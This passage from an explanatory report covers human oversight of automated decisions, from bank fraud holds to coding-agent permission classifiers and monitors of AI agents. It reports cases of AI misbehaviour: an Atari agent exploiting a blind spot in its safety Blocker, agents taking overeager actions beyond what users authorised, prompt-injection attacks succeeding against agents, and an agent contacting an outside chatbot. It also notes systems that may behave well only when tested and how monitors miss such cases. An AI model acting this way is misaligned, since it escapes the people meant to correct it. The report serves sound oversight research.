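The two British measures against APP scams began in the same month, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the delays. On 7 October 2024, three weeks before the delay rules took effect, banks became liable for refunding most victims, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half.

Frontier Economics estimates that scam losses have since been about 21%, or £73 million a year, lower than in 2023. Losses per £1 million sent fell from £181 to £116. It attributes at least part of the fall to the refund rule, because the banks with the highest fraud rates, which had the most to lose, generally improved the most. This is suggestive, but unusually high rates often fall anyway. The study did not separately estimate the effects of the delay rules or the name check, which were outside its scope.

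Figures from the banking industry body, UK Finance, seem to contradict this, showing that APP losses rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million (Payment Expert, 2026). UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counts it when the payment was made. Investment scams can take more than a year to be discovered, so many of the claims that banks closed in 2025 probably concern payments made before the new rules.

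UK Finance objects that Frontier Economics' method misses scams that victims report late. Frontier Economics acknowledges this but finds that the two sets of figures broadly agree once it counts by claim date and leaves out investment scams. The fall therefore looks real for scams that victims notice quickly, but nobody can yet say whether investment scams have fallen. Some criminals may also have moved to payments that the refund rule doesn't cover, such as international transfers, where consumers' losses rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025.

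The evidence on how screening affects legitimate payments is much weaker. Banks told Frontier Economics that they now freeze more payments and ask more questions, but they did not supply comparable figures for how many payments they hold or how many of those are legitimate. One bank said that it held more payments at first, but has since become faster at resolving holds and stops fewer legitimate payments. The ombudsman who handles customers' complaints reported relatively few about delays. Delays may harm businesses more than consumers, since one held transfer can leave a whole staff unpaid.

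Individual banks should have the missing numbers, because the FCA expects them to record the grounds for each delay, its length and whether the payment went through. The Treasury, which wrote the rules, does not collect data on their use, according to a minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Blake, 2026, *Payments*). Without the banks' records, outsiders cannot check whether the real ratio of honest payments to frauds is closer to 7 or 62.

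The EU's name check has its first full calendar year in 2026, so it is too early to compare annual fraud losses before and after its introduction. The preamble's account of sanctions screening remains the clearest evidence that the ten-second limit led banks to refuse legitimate payments.

### Review after the decision

When a British bank approves a scam payment, the victim can claim a refund, and staff can review the claim without delaying a payment. In the first 18 months of the refund rules, victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible claims, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026). The share was 65% when losses that banks judged ineligible were included. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that the regulator planned to open a consultation in December 2026, after finding that victims' chances of a refund still vary from bank to bank.

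When software wrongly refuses a payment, a customer in the EU may have rights under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. A bank may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the customer, if a law authorises them, or if the customer has explicitly consented. When the bank relies on a contract or consent, the customer can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide its own safeguards.

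Refusing a payment for a coffee is unlikely to count as a significant effect, while freezing an account so that someone can't pay the rent probably would. Most refused payments fall between the two. Even when the article applies, the bank normally has a month to respond. That is soon enough to unfreeze an account or correct a customer's record, but usually too late to get the flat or flight the payment was for.

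A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR when an analyst is involved. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, an analyst who always follows the fraud score may not count as a human decision-maker.

The EU's AI Act instead regulates how companies design and use the software. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it is going wrong, avoid trusting it too readily, and override or stop it. For the uses listed in Annex III, this duty will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The list includes software that assesses whether people are creditworthy, but that entry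 exempts software used to detect financial fraud. A bank will therefore have to arrange human oversight of the system that scores a customer for a loan, but the credit entry does not require it for the system that blocks the customer's payments.

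## Predicting what a reviewer would say: the counterfactual loop and its tests

Evorus's automated votes were a small example of predicted approval, and some classifiers now approve coding agents' actions in a similar way. A bank could likewise have its fraud software predict what an analyst would decide about a payment. This removes the wait for a reviewer, but the operator still has to check whether the predictions are right, and checking all of them would take as much work as reviewing every action.

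### Christiano's proposal

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested a way to check them cheaply in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*. (Arbital was a website for explaining and debating such ideas.) Each time the system needs a person's judgment, it does the following:

1. It decides at random whether to consult a person. In Christiano's example, the chance is one in 100,000.
2. If the action is one of the few selected, a person receives the relevant context and gives a judgment, possibly long after the system has acted.
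3. For every action, selected or not, the system predicts what the person would say if consulted, and acts on that prediction.

The person's judgments become examples that improve later predictions. A "counterfactual" is what would have happened in other circumstances, which here means what the person would have said. The person reviews even the selected actions asynchronously, so latency depends only on the software.

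Christiano's main reasons for predicting a reviewer's answer instead of always asking are that human time is expensive and human answers are slow. If consultations are rare, one person can oversee thousands of machines. A reviewer, or even a committee, can also spend hours on a decision the machine made in seconds, so the software learns to predict a more careful judgment than anyone could give on the spot.

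Christiano suggests testing whether software is good enough by recording the circumstances of a decision, having people deliberate about it at length, and checking whether the software or a person deciding quickly comes closer to their conclusion. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports a similar comparison for content moderation, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to measure agreement with specialists' decisions. In two policy areas, a majority vote of three language models came within 1.8 and 0.6 points of a single trained reviewer. A majority vote of three human reviewers, a more careful process, beat the single reviewer by 3.4 and 2.7 points.

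Christiano would still consult people sometimes, because reviewers need practice and the software needs examples. A capable system might need very few examples, just as someone who hears a colleague say "please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the colleague would object to dropping them. A weaker system would have to consult people regularly, though many machines could share the answers.

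### Why the consultations are random

Developers usually label a set of examples, train a system on them and then release it. The system can fail later because conditions change, or because it relied on a coincidence in the examples. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano proposes taking the examples from the system's real decisions for as long as it runs. The selection happens after each decision, and the system cannot predict which decisions will be selected.

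Unpredictable selection makes the checked decisions typical of the unchecked ones. A system that cannot predict which decisions will be checked cannot behave well only on those, just as a restaurant has to keep its kitchen clean if it doesn't know when the inspector is coming.

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, adds that the system's prediction must not influence the person's answer. Otherwise a reviewer who sees "approve" on the screen may agree because of it, making the prediction self-fulfilling. Dai also warns that a system that keeps learning may still perform badly while it adjusts to new conditions.

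### Ten disasters in a million

Suppose a system takes a million actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one. Reviewing them all would take about 8,333 hours, or more than a thousand people working eight-hour shifts. Reviewing one in 1,000 would take about 8.3 hours, slightly more than one person's shift.

This sample is large enough to reveal common mistakes. If 1% of the actions are bad, it will contain about ten of them. But suppose that only ten of the million actions are disastrous. If there are k disasters and each has a probability p of being in the sample, the chance that the sample contains at least one is

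$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With k = 10 and p = 0.001, this is about 1%.

| Share of actions reviewed | Review time per day | Chance of seeing a disaster that day | Average wait to see one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 minutes | 0.01% | 27 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3 hours | 1% | 100 days |
| 1 in 100 | 83 hours | 10% | 10 days |
| 1 in 4 | 2,083 hours | 94% | 1 day |

At a sampling rate of one in 1,000, about a thousand disasters would happen before a reviewer saw the first. A day's sample with no disasters is also weak evidence of safety. If the sample has 1,000 items, it rules out only rates above roughly 3,000 disasters a day, at the usual 95% confidence level.

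Christiano's example of the boxes is a partial answer to this objection, because software may correctly predict that a person would object to a disaster it has never seen. But random sampling cannot confirm that the software does this. It could predict a million ordinary judgments correctly and still be wrong about the ten that matter, and the reviewer's sample would not reveal those errors for months.

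Reviewers could instead look for disasters before the system runs. Christiano (2016), in *Learning with catastrophes*, considers failures so bad that they must not happen even once, when there is no time to ask anyone while the system acts. A second program generates situations in which the system might do something disastrous, and a reviewer judges the results. The system trains on each disaster until the second program can find no more. If half of the generated cases were disasters, a reviewer who checked 1,000 cases a day would see 500 disasters a day instead of one every 100 days.

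Christiano did not think this method could work on its own. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that users may discover dangerous inputs that the search missed, and that an intelligent system might behave well whenever it suspects it is being tested. Invented cases are more likely to raise this suspicion than random samples of real decisions, because they may look different from real work.

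### Reasonable predictions that add up to a disaster

Christiano also argued that replacing consultations with predictions adds little danger. He claimed that if a system that is safe when it consults people acts on predicted answers instead, it will fail catastrophically only if a prediction is wrong or the consulting system would have failed too. He claimed further that, as long as the person behaves sensibly, the wrong prediction would have to be an obvious and bad mistake.

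Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), another AI safety researcher, mostly accepted the first claim but questioned what counts as an obvious mistake. He imagined ten barrels that a person can look into but the software cannot. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth contains white balls, and the software predicts "red" again. The mistake is obvious to the person, but the prediction is reasonable given the software's evidence. For Yudkowsky, the reason to keep people in the loop is that such a gap might appear in a critical new case.

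His other example concerns small errors that accumulate. Suppose a person says something important, such as that the project has drifted from its purpose, in about one round of instructions in a hundred. The best prediction for any single round is that the person won't say it, so software that always chooses the most likely answer will never say it. Over a hundred rounds, though, the person has a 63% chance of saying it at least once.

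The software could choose among possible answers in proportion to their probabilities. It would then give the warning about as often as the person would, but not necessarily when the project was drifting. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that a good predictor would notice the warning was overdue. He answered that there may be only a gradual decline, with no final round at which the missing warning becomes obvious.

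Christiano's original proposal accepted that a weak predictor would make errors that a real reviewer would catch. He argued that these would be mistakes about what people want, not the result of the system having different preferences of its own. This is some comfort if the operator can reverse the mistakes, as when a bank wrongly holds a payment, but much less if a single mistake kills someone. Yudkowsky thought he and Christiano disagreed mainly about how accurately the AI systems that people should build could predict human behaviour.

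### A test on Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested a simpler form of predicted approval on agents that were learning Atari video games by trial and error. They chose one outcome in each game to treat as a catastrophe, then proceeded as follows:

1. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the person blocked the move and substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty.
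2. The researchers trained an image-recognition program, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. They set it to block doubtful moves, because missing a catastrophe was worse than blocking a safe move.
3. The Blocker took over for 12 to 24 hours, with the game at normal speed.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
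| Space Invaders | The player shoots their own barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The player loses a life on the first level | Deaths fell from 5,000 to 100 per million frames |

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Penalising catastrophes without blocking them reduced their number but never eliminated them. In Pong, the agent gradually forgot how bad the outcome was and tried to cause it again, so the Blocker had to stay on permanently.

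Road Runner went worse partly because the player can die in many different ways. The agent could also gain by losing a life at the right moment, because it could then repeat part of the first level, where it scored more than on the harder second level. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer, the Coyote. The Blocker probably misclassified this position because it looked unlike the others, and deaths rose almost to the level without oversight. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's training data. After retraining, deaths fell by a factor of 20.

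Random consultation would have exposed this failure quickly because the agent repeated it so often. The early Blocker allowed an average of 2,000 deaths per million frames. A person checking one frame in 1,000 would have seen about two of those deaths in 13 minutes of work, but would typically have seen the first only after about a thousand had occurred.

The human time needed to train a Blocker is

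$$C=t\times\rho\times N$$

where t is the time a person takes per observation, N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker has to learn from, and ρ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to a little over four hours. The new agent attempted catastrophes often. Once it had learned to avoid them, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that careful, a person would have had to watch for 110 days around the clock to collect the same 120 examples.

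For a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, Saunders and colleagues estimated that an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with dangerous ledges, and that a person would need at least a year to watch them. These estimates are now dated, because the Blocker learned from images without any general knowledge of what people consider dangerous, and a modern language model might need far fewer examples. Better general knowledge helps less with the Road Runner problem, because an agent that gains from a catastrophe will keep searching for one that its overseer mistakes for a safe move.

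### Asking when the software is uncertain

Saunders and colleagues suggested, among other remedies, calling the person back only when the agent approaches an unfamiliar situation. More generally, a system can act on confident predictions and refer uncertain ones to a reviewer. This uses the reviewer's time better than random checks, but it misses confident mistakes.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured how often language models that judge other models' answers are confident when they are wrong. On one benchmark, 38% of GPT-5.4's errors were verdicts it had given a probability of at least 90%. A system that sent a person only the verdicts below that level would have missed all of these errors. The share was 21% for JEV, the paper's own judge. Increasing the number of labelled examples used to set the review threshold from 96 to 384 cut the median share of cases passed on for review from 32% to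 13%, and the risk of error from 5.2% to 2.9%.

Reviewing only uncertain cases also loses the benefit of random selection, because reviewers never see the cases in which the software is confident but wrong. An operator can avoid this by using most of the review time for uncertain cases and the rest for a random sample of confident ones. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a method for consulting experts as rarely as possible while keeping the share of AI errors that escape review below a limit chosen by the user.

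### Learning to defer

Uncertainty alone is a poor reason to ask a person who is likely to be wrong too. Research on *learning to defer* trains software to take account of the person's strengths as well as its own. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier, which predicts the answer, together with a rejector, which decides whether to pass the case to the expert. If every mistake is equally bad, the best rule is to pass on a case when

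$$\max_y \Pr(Y=y\mid x)\;\le\;\Pr(M=Y\mid x)-c(x)$$

Here x is the information the software has, Y is the correct answer, M is the expert's answer, and c is the cost of asking, measured as a fraction of the cost of a mistake. The left side is the chance that the software's best answer is right.

Suppose the software is 80% likely to be right and the expert 95%. If asking the expert is a tenth as bad as making a mistake, we subtract 10 points from the expert's 95%. That leaves 85%, which is still above 80%, so the software should ask. If a long queue makes asking twice as bad, the expert's figure falls to 75% and the software should answer by itself. Waiting time can therefore change who should decide, even if their accuracy stays the same.

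Mozannar and Sontag train both parts together because a classifier trained separately is needlessly fitted to cases that the expert will handle. In their example, the data contain two groups, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A simple classifier trained on all the data does badly on both groups. Joint training fits the classifier to the smaller group and leaves the larger one to the expert. In simulations of this kind, joint training improved combined accuracy by an average of 6.4 percentage points over separate training.

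In practice, the method adds "ask the expert" to the classifier's list of possible answers. For each training example, it minimises

$$-\log p_{\text{correct}}-\mathbb{1}[M=Y]\,\log p_{\text{ask}}$$

The first term rewards the software for giving the correct answer a high probability. The second applies only when the expert was right, and rewards the software for giving a high probability to asking the expert.

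The gains were smaller on real photographs. Mozannar and Sontag used crowd workers' labels for small pictures of ten subjects, such as cats and horses, to simulate an average human annotator, who was right 95.2% of the time. The jointly trained system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the separately trained one. However, it passed 48% of the pictures to the annotator instead of 21%. The two methods performed about equally well in a test on hate speech with simulated experts.

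*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that the training method is not guaranteed to find a perfect division of work, even when one is possible for the models being trained. Operators also have to learn from incomplete evidence, since they see the expert's answer only for cases they pass on, and only after the expert has finished. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies this problem when cases queue for experts, and factors the delay to waiting cases into the decision to ask.

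### How much review a target requires

Recent medical studies show that the amount of review needed depends heavily on which cases are chosen. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) used a language model to divide patients' drug treatments into successive stages. Clinicians then corrected some of the results. To reduce the remaining errors to 5%, they had to review 82% of patients when choosing at random, 62% when starting with those about whom the model reported the least confidence, and 45% when using the study's own selection method. The study treated the clinicians' answers as correct when calculating these figures.

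Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, compared 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence level, and any verdict below a chosen threshold counted as going to a clinician. The researchers set the thresholds on half the cases and tested them on the other half. The reliability of the combined system is

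$$R=c\,a+(1-c)\,a_h$$

where c is the share of verdicts accepted without review, a is the accuracy of those verdicts, and a_h is the accuracy of human review. No clinicians took part in the test, so the researchers assumed that a_h was 90%.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Share sent to review for a 76% target | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated accuracy of the verdicts accepted | 78% | 84% |
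| Combined reliability | 82.8% | 85.6% |

The two systems were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human work than Sonnet 5 because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which of its verdicts were right. Both systems exceeded the 76% target because the researchers required a safety margin.

However, comparing models at a single target can mislead. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five confidence levels, so the only threshold that met the target with its margin sent every case to review. Qwen-3.7-Plus had a more informative confidence score than the equally accurate MiniMax-M3, but it needed review for 62% of cases, compared with 34% for MiniMax-M3, because its nearest usable threshold greatly overshot the target.

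Chatrath and colleagues also found that every system needed human review of more than 90% of cases to reach a target accuracy of 85%. Much of this follows from their assumptions. They added a five-point safety margin, so they had to aim for 90%, which was also the accuracy they assumed for reviewers. That accuracy sets a ceiling, which would be higher with more accurate reviewers and lower with rushed ones.

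At a million actions a day and 30 seconds per review, reviewers would need about 2,470 hours to cover each day's reviews at Sonnet 5's rate and about 3,270 at GPT-5.4's. Reviewing the random sample of one in 1,000 actions takes only 8.3 hours, but it corrects almost none of the day's mistakes.

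## Approving the actions of coding agents

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can now act on a prediction that the user would approve, in cases where they once had to wait for the user's answer. Both are coding agents, which connect a language model to tools for reading and editing files, running commands and fetching web pages. A user describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and the agent takes one action at a time, using each result to choose the next, until it finishes or needs help. An agent with a programmer's access to a computer can delete work, publish private code or disrupt a live service, so both products stop and ask for permission before certain actions.

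Claude Code's original settings required the user to approve every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and needs approval only for actions that reach outside it, such as contacting a website. Both products keep a human in the loop by showing the user a permission prompt with the proposed action and waiting for an answer. Waiting is usually a safe fallback because an idle agent doesn't block traffic or lose anyone money, but it delays the work.

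### How a few seconds become an hour

Suppose that an agent has 20 minutes of work to do and stops for permission every two minutes, which makes nine prompts before the final stretch. The user needs five seconds to decide on each. These figures are assumptions. If W is the working time, n the number of prompts, a the average time before the user notices a prompt and d the time to decide, the task takes

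$$T=W+n(a+d)$$

| What the user does | Time to notice a prompt | Total time | Share of time idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches the screen | none | 21 minutes | 4% |
| Responds to a notification | 1 minute | 30 minutes | 33% |
| Does other work and checks back ten minutes after each approval | 8 minutes | 93 minutes | 78% |

The nine decisions take 45 seconds in every row. In the last row, the agent works for two minutes, then waits eight minutes for the user to return. Real sessions may be similar. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. That probably includes waiting for new instructions, so permission prompts would account for only part of it.

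Waiting for approval delays short tasks less, because the user has no time to leave. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code works for a median of 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. But the longest one in a thousand runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch a screen for that long in case a prompt appears.

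### What a high approval rate shows

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many users may be approving by reflex, as Anthropic suggests, but the approval rate is poor evidence of this because most prompts are for harmless commands. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous and users rejected nothing else, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of prompts, and one who missed six out of seven dangerous commands would approve 99.99%. Both rates are higher than 97%, so many of the actual rejections probably concern commands that were safe but unwanted.

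To measure how much attention people pay to approval prompts, Anthropic hired a research vendor to run a study with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software changed the text of one approval prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

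The testers had no code of their own to lose, so programmers working on their own projects may be more careful. The decline is harder to explain by low stakes, since the stakes were equally low throughout. It fits *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But testers who clicked through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start, and the published figures do not separate the two effects.

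Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. More experienced users avoid prompts more often. In Anthropic's earlier data, people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 did so in over 40%.

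Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (continuous stretches of the agent's work) compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which would make them humans on the loop. The reasons for interrupting only partly support this. In 32% of cases users were supplying technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users were steering the work, and a user can do that well without noticing a dangerous command.

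### Auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier's judgment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed, unless the rule is so broad that it would let almost any program run.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead. Programmers normally keep a history of these files, so they can see and reverse a change later.
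3. The classifier judges everything else, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project. A fast first pass answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. A slower second pass reasons about the actions that the first one flagged.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. If it is running with no user present, it stops.

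The classifier has to predict whether the user's instructions cover the action. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a project), and the agent prepares to delete the copies on a shared server. Auto mode should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's own explanations, which might bias its prediction.

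Auto mode relies on predicted approval, but without the random human consultations in Christiano's counterfactual loop. It asks the user after the classifier has repeatedly refused actions, so the user isn't asked about an action that the classifier wrongly approves.

Anthropic tested the classifier on real actions from its employees' sessions and on synthetic attempts to send private data elsewhere. In an "overeager" action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

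| Test | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send out data missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass reduces wrongful blocks from 850 to 40 in every 10,000 harmless actions, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the first pass had caught. After a wrongful block, the agent usually needs only one more attempt and doesn't wait for a person. The 17% miss rate is more worrying but less certain, because it represents only about nine actions. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission.

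When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it wrote that the change was arguably a step backwards for anyone who checked every action carefully. It still made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and announced in October that it would extend this to most Claude apps. It argued that few people check carefully. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw, including 800 that a tester approved, and missed only six that a tester caught. Having the testers review every command as well would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%.

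Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the projects it protects, and its miss rate on similar attacks fell from 12% to 7%. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions themselves.

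### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released its equivalent in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the sandbox and its limits stay the same, and only the reviewer changes. When Codex needs to reach outside the sandbox, a separate agent considers the request. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

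Manual approval would have caused 720 interruptions. Trębacz and colleagues say the number of interruptions usually falls by a factor of about 200. At that rate, the user in the earlier example, who had nine prompts per task, would see one prompt every 22 tasks.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What passes without review | Reading, searching and edits inside the project | Actions inside the sandbox |
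| Wrongful blocking | 0.4% of harmless actions | 0.9% of reviewed actions |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| After repeated refusals | Returns to asking the user | Stops the agent |

These rates are not comparable, because each company used its own test cases. At Anthropic's request, a company called Trajectory Labs compared the two products directly on *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack the agent. In 720 attempts, no attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, and 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But attacks on recent Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks off, so the gap comes almost entirely from the models. Auto-review still made a large difference to Codex, where 19% of attacks succeeded without it.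 OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. They add that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, which would need other kinds of monitoring.

### Whether oversight wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of today's agents damages the abilities people need to supervise them. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so users take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes. They also get less practice at the work itself, so they become less able to notice when something is wrong. The argument extends a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed that automation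 takes away the practice operators need for when it fails.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company treats users' approval as a sign of success when it trains the next model, tired users reward whatever is easiest to approve. The new model would produce more confident summaries and simpler-looking plans, and users would examine them even less.

Some parts of this argument are better supported than others. The testers' falling catch rate is decent evidence of fatigue within a session, while the feedback loop is a prediction. For a lasting loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely more on research into other kinds of automation, programmers' accounts of their own work, and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

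One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine's user judges a document, whereas an agent's user must authorise actions while the plan is still unfolding. This difference makes adaptation harder but does not rule it out.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study, shows how confident people can be when their own checks fail. Thirty-six participants each worked on six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks and code that visibly failed the automatic checks in another two. In the other two, its code passed the checks but contained a silent defect, such as breaking a less obvious requirement. Participants knew that the automatic checks covered only basic functions.

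Participants found and fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. Average confidence was almost the same whether or not they had fixed the defect. Python beginners fixed 17% of the defects, while advanced Python programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so these results give little support to the idea that users will adapt simply by using agents more.

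Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent checking. Even so, a limit of about six minutes per task would have ended many of the successful reviews early.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task that had failed its checks, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

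Auto mode would not have caught these defects, because a faulty calculation in a project file is an ordinary edit, which it allows without consulting the classifier. Users who automate the permission prompts therefore still have to judge whether plausible finished code is right, which these participants did badly.

### Fewer and better prompts

The usual response to fatigue is to interrupt people less often and for better reasons. Anthropic's data give this some support. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. They see a plan while they still have the task in mind, and one decision covers many later steps. Users may also reject plans because they prefer another approach, so the higher rejection rate does not prove that they would spot a dangerous plan.

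Faas and colleagues found a similar benefit when they gave their eight tutors a filter for choosing which student conversations to review. The tutors found the work more stimulating, although the study did not measure whether they caught more mistakes.

Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend setting clear limits within which an agent can act alone, and letting it finish a unit of work so that the user can review all the changes together. They therefore disagree with the companies less about the number of prompts than about what else people need. They propose measures such as regular breaks, practice without AI, and planted errors that reveal when a reviewer has stopped paying attention. Planted errors would have to be frequent if alertness after a failure fades as quickly as it seemed to in the laboratory. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers this way is also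 workplace surveillance, which employers could use to judge performance.

A rare prompt could take much longer to answer than the five seconds in the example, because the user first has to understand the situation. When auto mode returns to the user after three refusals, the user may not have looked at the session for an hour and has to decide about a step on which the agent has already failed repeatedly. Fewer prompts clearly save time, but they may not preserve attention if the user can no longer follow the work when one arrives.

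### Acting on alerts inside AI companies

The companies that build these agents also use them in large numbers. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at once in August 2026, according to Pistillo and colleagues of Apollo Research. At this scale, most review is asynchronous. Other AI models read records of the agents' work and flag anything suspicious. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records a week, software filters and summarises them, and people review about 50.

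Even a correct alert prevents nothing until someone acts on it. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report their *time-to-review-and-patch*, which runs from the agent's action to the moment people have dealt with the problem. They illustrate it with an incident that OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent contacted a chatbot outside the company:

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the agent's behaviour to the alert | up to 15 minutes |
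| From the alert to the start of human review | 3 minutes |
| From the start of review to the end of the run | about 2.5 hours |

The monitor worked, and a person responded almost immediately. Nearly nine-tenths of the delay came afterwards, while the agent could continue working.

A surge of alerts could make the wait for review much longer. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 alerts and people could review 50 a week, clearing the backlog could take years. At that rate it would take 100 weeks, but 50 is the number that people normally review after filtering, and they may be able to review far more in an emergency. One decision might also settle many alerts if they had the same cause, as the robotaxis' requests did in the San Francisco blackout.

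Fast review is also useful only if the reviewers are right. Pistillo and colleagues note that companies have tested their automated monitors with planted failures but have published no comparable test of the people who handle the alerts. They suggest copying the American airport security agency, which projects images of fictitious weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether staff notice.

### Stopping quickly and judging quickly

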